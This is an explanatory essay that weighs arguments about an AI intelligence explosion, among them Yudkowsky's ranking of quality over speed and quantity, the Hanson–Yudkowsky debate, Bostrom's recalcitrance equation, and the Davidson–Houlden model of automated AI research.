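In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In the passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Good does not say whether these "even better machines" would be faster, larger or better designed. Yudkowsky thinks design would matter most.

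### Yudkowsky's ranking

Yudkowsky ranks the gains from more minds, larger minds, faster minds and better-designed minds as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". He does not rank size and speed against each other. He uses "quality" to mean better cognitive algorithms, which are the procedures a mind uses to solve problems.

| Change | What it provides | Yudkowsky's reason for its rank |
|---|---|---|
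| Quantity | More minds of the same kind | Separate minds can share their thoughts only through slow channels such as speech |
| Size | Larger minds | A processor does at least as well as the same hardware split into ten poorly connected parts |
| Speed | Faster minds | A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones in turn, but several slow ones cannot always replace a fast one |
| Quality | Better algorithms | No number of chimpanzees could match a person's intellectual work |

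A chess game from 1999 illustrates that adding more minds is one of the weaker ways to raise intelligence. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, played over the internet against a team that chose its moves by vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. The team played much better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the evidence is substantially weakened because Kasparov could read the team's online discussions, while the team had no such access to his thinking.

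Chess programs provide evidence that better design can matter more than faster hardware. Yudkowsky says a modern program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern computer. He notes that Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than Kasparov while running at 2.8 billion operations a second. By his crude estimate, a human brain performs about 3.6 million times as many. But only part of Kasparov's brain was working on chess, and a better design for chess isn't necessarily a better design for thinking in general.

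The comparison with chimpanzees shows that more minds cannot always replace better ones. It does not show how much of the human advantage comes from brain size and how much from design, because human brains are both larger and differently designed.

Recent progress in AI also gives the ranking only limited support. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, assumes that half of this progress came from better software and half from more computing power. This split is an assumption, and it does not compare the resources that went into each half. But Yudkowsky's 2013 claim that progress in AI had always been mostly about software is harder to defend now.

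### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting large gains from better design is the history of human intelligence. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Our ancestors became much more intelligent over about five million years, mainly because their brains' algorithms improved.
2. Later improvements did not take much longer to evolve than earlier ones.
3. Natural selection finds improvements slowly and without foresight, so engineers should find them more easily.
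4. Nothing suggests that improvements suddenly become much harder just above the human level.
5. Natural selection did not become a better designer as brains improved, but AI systems that design their successors would.
6. Such systems could therefore improve at an accelerating pace.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about algorithms by pointing out that brain size increased only about fourfold. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so he thinks our ancestors would have reached human intelligence much sooner if a larger brain had been enough. Yet he concedes that a human brain looks much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain. His explanation is that evolution has to make changes that depend on each other one at a time, and had too few generations to build a new organ. This explains why the brains look alike, but not whether the small differences in design mattered more than size.

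Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and us. We would need to know how much intelligence rose in each interval to conclude that improving it did not become harder, and we cannot measure that rise directly from fossils.

Yudkowsky therefore adds an argument based on energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, people should have evolved smaller brains that used less energy. Brains grew instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. But a benefit in evolution means more surviving offspring. If people competed for mates by being cleverer than their rivals, a slightly better brain could lead to many more offspring without solving many more practical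 problems. Yudkowsky accepts that such competition would make the gains in intelligence look larger than they were.

The claim that natural selection is slow is better supported. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. If it does spread, it takes about 875 generations to reach everyone in a population of 500,000. Engineers can copy an improvement to every machine at once. They can also plan several changes that only work together, which are hard to produce through natural selection. However, evolution started hundreds of millions of years earlier, and some steps that evolved easily may be hard to engineer.

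Yudkowsky thinks intelligence could rise well above the human level, because most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. A pocket calculator can do this without being intelligent, so such weaknesses do not show how easy it would be to improve reasoning in general.

The most important difference between AI and evolution is that an improved AI can be better at designing further improvements. But this feedback alone does not guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the designers' ability to find them.

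### Better architecture or more content

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that design differences between minds matter as much as Yudkowsky thinks. The two debated the question in a series of blog posts and again in person in 2011. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson describing the scenario he rejects, in which a small team applies one big architectural innovation to its AI system and then advances very quickly.

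Hanson thinks minds differ mainly in the knowledge and specialised methods they have accumulated. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general. Most valuable tools in the economy are specific, and he sees no reason why mental tools should be different. He also thinks people acquired language and culture through several modest brain improvements, without a clear change in architecture. In nine years as an AI researcher, he says, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

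On this view, to get far ahead a system would need thousands of separate improvements rather than one redesign. People and other AI systems would be finding many of those improvements too. Progress could still be fast. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson expects an economy with human-level AI to take between a month and a year to double, compared with about 15 years in 2013.

Yudkowsky replies that content helps only a mind that can use it. He thinks chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years, even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain. He also argues that if shared knowledge explains human success, AI systems could benefit from it far more than people do. An AI system could copy a skill that takes a person years to learn from an expert.

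Schooling raises test scores without making people react faster or greatly enlarging their working memory, which fits Hanson's view of differences among people. This is weak evidence about differences between species or AI designs, because pupils all have broadly the same kind of brain. Language models provide some evidence for both sides. Training on a stronger model's solutions can improve a model without changing its layers, but extra layers probably let a transformer solve problems in a single pass that it couldn't solve with fewer layers, however much it was trained.

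### Whether one improvement leads to the next

Chalmers asks whether people could extend the method that produces human-level AI to produce something more intelligent. Some methods can't be extended this way. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but getting better at having children would not give them more intelligent ones. A perfect software copy of a brain would think only as well as the original, so more accurate copying could not improve on the original. Developers have so far succeeded by training larger networks on more data, but this does not show how far they can extend the method.

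The size of each improvement matters too. Chalmers calls the key assumption the proportionality thesis. In the version that Yudkowsky quotes, raising the designers' intelligence by some amount raises the intelligence of the systems they can design by the same amount. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points on some scale, and each later one is k times as large as the one before:

| k | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain if the rounds never end |
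|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 points | 50 points |
| 1.0 | 100 points | No limit |
| 1.2 | 260 points | No limit |

If each improvement is 20% smaller than the last, even an endless process adds only 50 points. Yudkowsky uses k in a related way and compares it to the number of neutrons that each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. A self-sustaining process can therefore be slow if its generation time is long.

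Bostrom also compares the designers' ability with the difficulty of the next step. *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes for the reading group on his book, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, adjusted for how effective that effort is, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If AI systems raise optimization power tenfold but the next improvement is 20 times as hard, progress slows by half.

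Bostrom allows for this possibility but does not predict it. He expects improvement to become easier at around the human level, partly because an AI could read the whole internet and its developers could buy more hardware. An objection in the reading-group notes is that neither step requires human-level intelligence, so developers will probably have taken both before AI reaches that level. Companies have since trained language models on much of the internet using enormous amounts of hardware, which supports the objection.

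Feedback stays weak while a system does only a small part of the work, as with Intel's use of its own chips. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching the web, making searches 10% faster saves the company only 0.05% of its working time. The feedback becomes strong only once the AI system does most of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom calls the crossover.

### A model of AI that improves its own software

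Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to do all AI research could set off runaway progress even without more computer chips. Davidson and Houlden's model tries to estimate how fast this would be. Leaving out constants that only set the units, its main equations are:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

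S is the level of AI software, R is the total research input, L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. The constant a sets the overall pace. The other three parameters have these meanings:

- λ measures how much extra research helps when people or AI systems do it at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software improves.
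- α measures how much research depends on labour compared with experiments.

Once AI systems do all the research, L grows in proportion to S, because better software provides more research labour. The model keeps C fixed, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λα − β). Progress therefore accelerates only if λα > β, which the paper writes as r > 1, where r = λα/β. This means that each doubling of software must increase useful research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

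The paper estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It assumes that software efficiency recently doubled every three months. Its central estimate is that full automation would at first make progress 8 times as fast, so efficiency would double in about 11 days. The table shows what would happen next if λα were 0.3, an illustrative value.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings |
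|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Takes 37% longer | 22 months |
| 1.0 | Takes the same time | 3.8 months |
| 1.2 | Takes 3% less time | 3.2 months |
| 3.6 | Takes 14% less time | 2.1 months |

At the old pace, ten doublings would have taken 30 months. In this example, the initial jump matters far more than whether progress then accelerates, unless r is well below 1. Acceleration would matter more over a longer period, but software would also approach a ceiling, according to the paper. In its model, r falls with each doubling until progress stops, when software is between a million and 10^16 times as efficient as at the start. This range involves a lot of guesswork.

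One of the model's most important assumptions, implicit in the equation for R, is that more thinking always increases R when C is fixed, however few experiments the researchers can run. If α were 0.5, for example, 900 times as much labour would multiply research input by 30, and another 900-fold increase would multiply it by 30 again. If some experiments are indispensable, progress would instead reach a limit that no amount of thinking could raise.

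Eth and Davidson consider both this problem and the months it takes to train an AI system from scratch. They think there are ways around both. Better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so they suggest that further gains could keep shortening the time both take. This is plausible for software, but it does not show that every necessary experiment would become faster.

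The estimate of r is also uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the claims in this debate rest on weak data and poorly specified models. It finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments. The paper's range for r runs from well below 1 to well above it, so current data cannot settle whether progress would accelerate.

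### Growing efficiency and growing intelligence

Ord points out that such models describe growing efficiency. If software becomes 10 times as efficient, a company can run 10 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, even if none of them is more intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. In Yudkowsky's ranking, having more of the same researchers would be a gain in quantity, the least valuable kind.

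A company can also use greater efficiency to train more capable models. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain in efficiency might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. He estimates that each would surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and an average one.

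The gain in capability depends on the assumption that each doubling of effective computing power will keep improving AI systems as much as it has recently. The model does not explain how this would happen or which abilities would improve.

Ord gives a reason why more computing power might not be enough for some abilities. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning that relies on programs to check a model's answers. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it cannot easily check whether a research project is worth starting or a political strategy is wise. Unlimited computing power would let current systems try any number of solutions, but they might still do worse than people on tasks where nothing can tell good answers from bad ones.

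This would not necessarily stop the feedback. Some results of AI research are easy to check, such as whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing power. AI systems could therefore keep making AI research more efficient while remaining weak in other fields. Ord regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could work on becoming more intelligent too.

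He adds that some measures make progress look more dramatic than it is. Suppose a system goes from making one mistake in every 100 tasks to one in every 10,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises 100-fold, but the share of tasks it gets right rises only from 99% to 99.99%. If it stopped making mistakes altogether, the first measure would become infinite and the second would reach 100%, but the system might still be unable to do other kinds of tasks.

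### From human studies to AI

The experiments on people might seem to show that faster AI systems will not become more intelligent. The argument would go as follows:

1. Making people faster has not made them more intelligent.
2. Raising intelligence therefore requires a change in structure.
3. An AI system that only becomes faster will therefore not become more intelligent.

The first premise describes the results so far, but no experiment has made people think much faster in general. Nicotine shortened reaction times by only about 4%, judging by the averages and spread in the study of 122 adults. Speed training produced larger gains, but mostly on tests that resembled the training. By contrast, speculative decoding often makes a language model two or three times as fast. Even if a 4% change had no effect on people, a much larger change might have one.

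The second step also fails, because even if speed were useless, a structural change would not be the only alternative. People can also learn, and learned skills are the simplest explanation of the gains from schooling. Training can likewise improve an AI model without changing its layers.

Whether a faster AI system is more capable depends on how it uses the extra speed. Users can let it write out longer reasoning or try more solutions in the same time, which helps a lot on some problems, especially in mathematics. If a faster and a slower version of the same model worked under the same deadline, someone comparing them might reasonably call the faster one more capable.

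The human results are also hard to apply to AI because the correlation between speed and g describes differences between people, not what would happen if one mind became 100 times faster. AI models may not differ in the same way either. A large model often writes more slowly than a small one but gives better answers, so speed and ability could even be negatively correlated across models.

The largest difference is that AI researchers can change the design of AI systems directly. A person who thinks faster still has the same brain, but an AI researcher that thinks faster could sooner find a better arrangement of layers, a better training method or better software for managing a model's memory. Its successor would then have a different structure, even if the researcher itself had gained only speed. This has limits because a trained network stores its abilities across billions of connection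 strengths that nobody can rewrite like ordinary program code. Developers usually have to change the design or the training and then retrain the network.

The argument is right that faster hardware alone will not improve a model's answers if the model takes the same steps, but this follows from how such models work, not from studies of people. The human studies show that test scores can rise without faster thinking. They do not show that a large gain in speed would be useless, and they cannot show how hard it will be to find better designs for AI systems.
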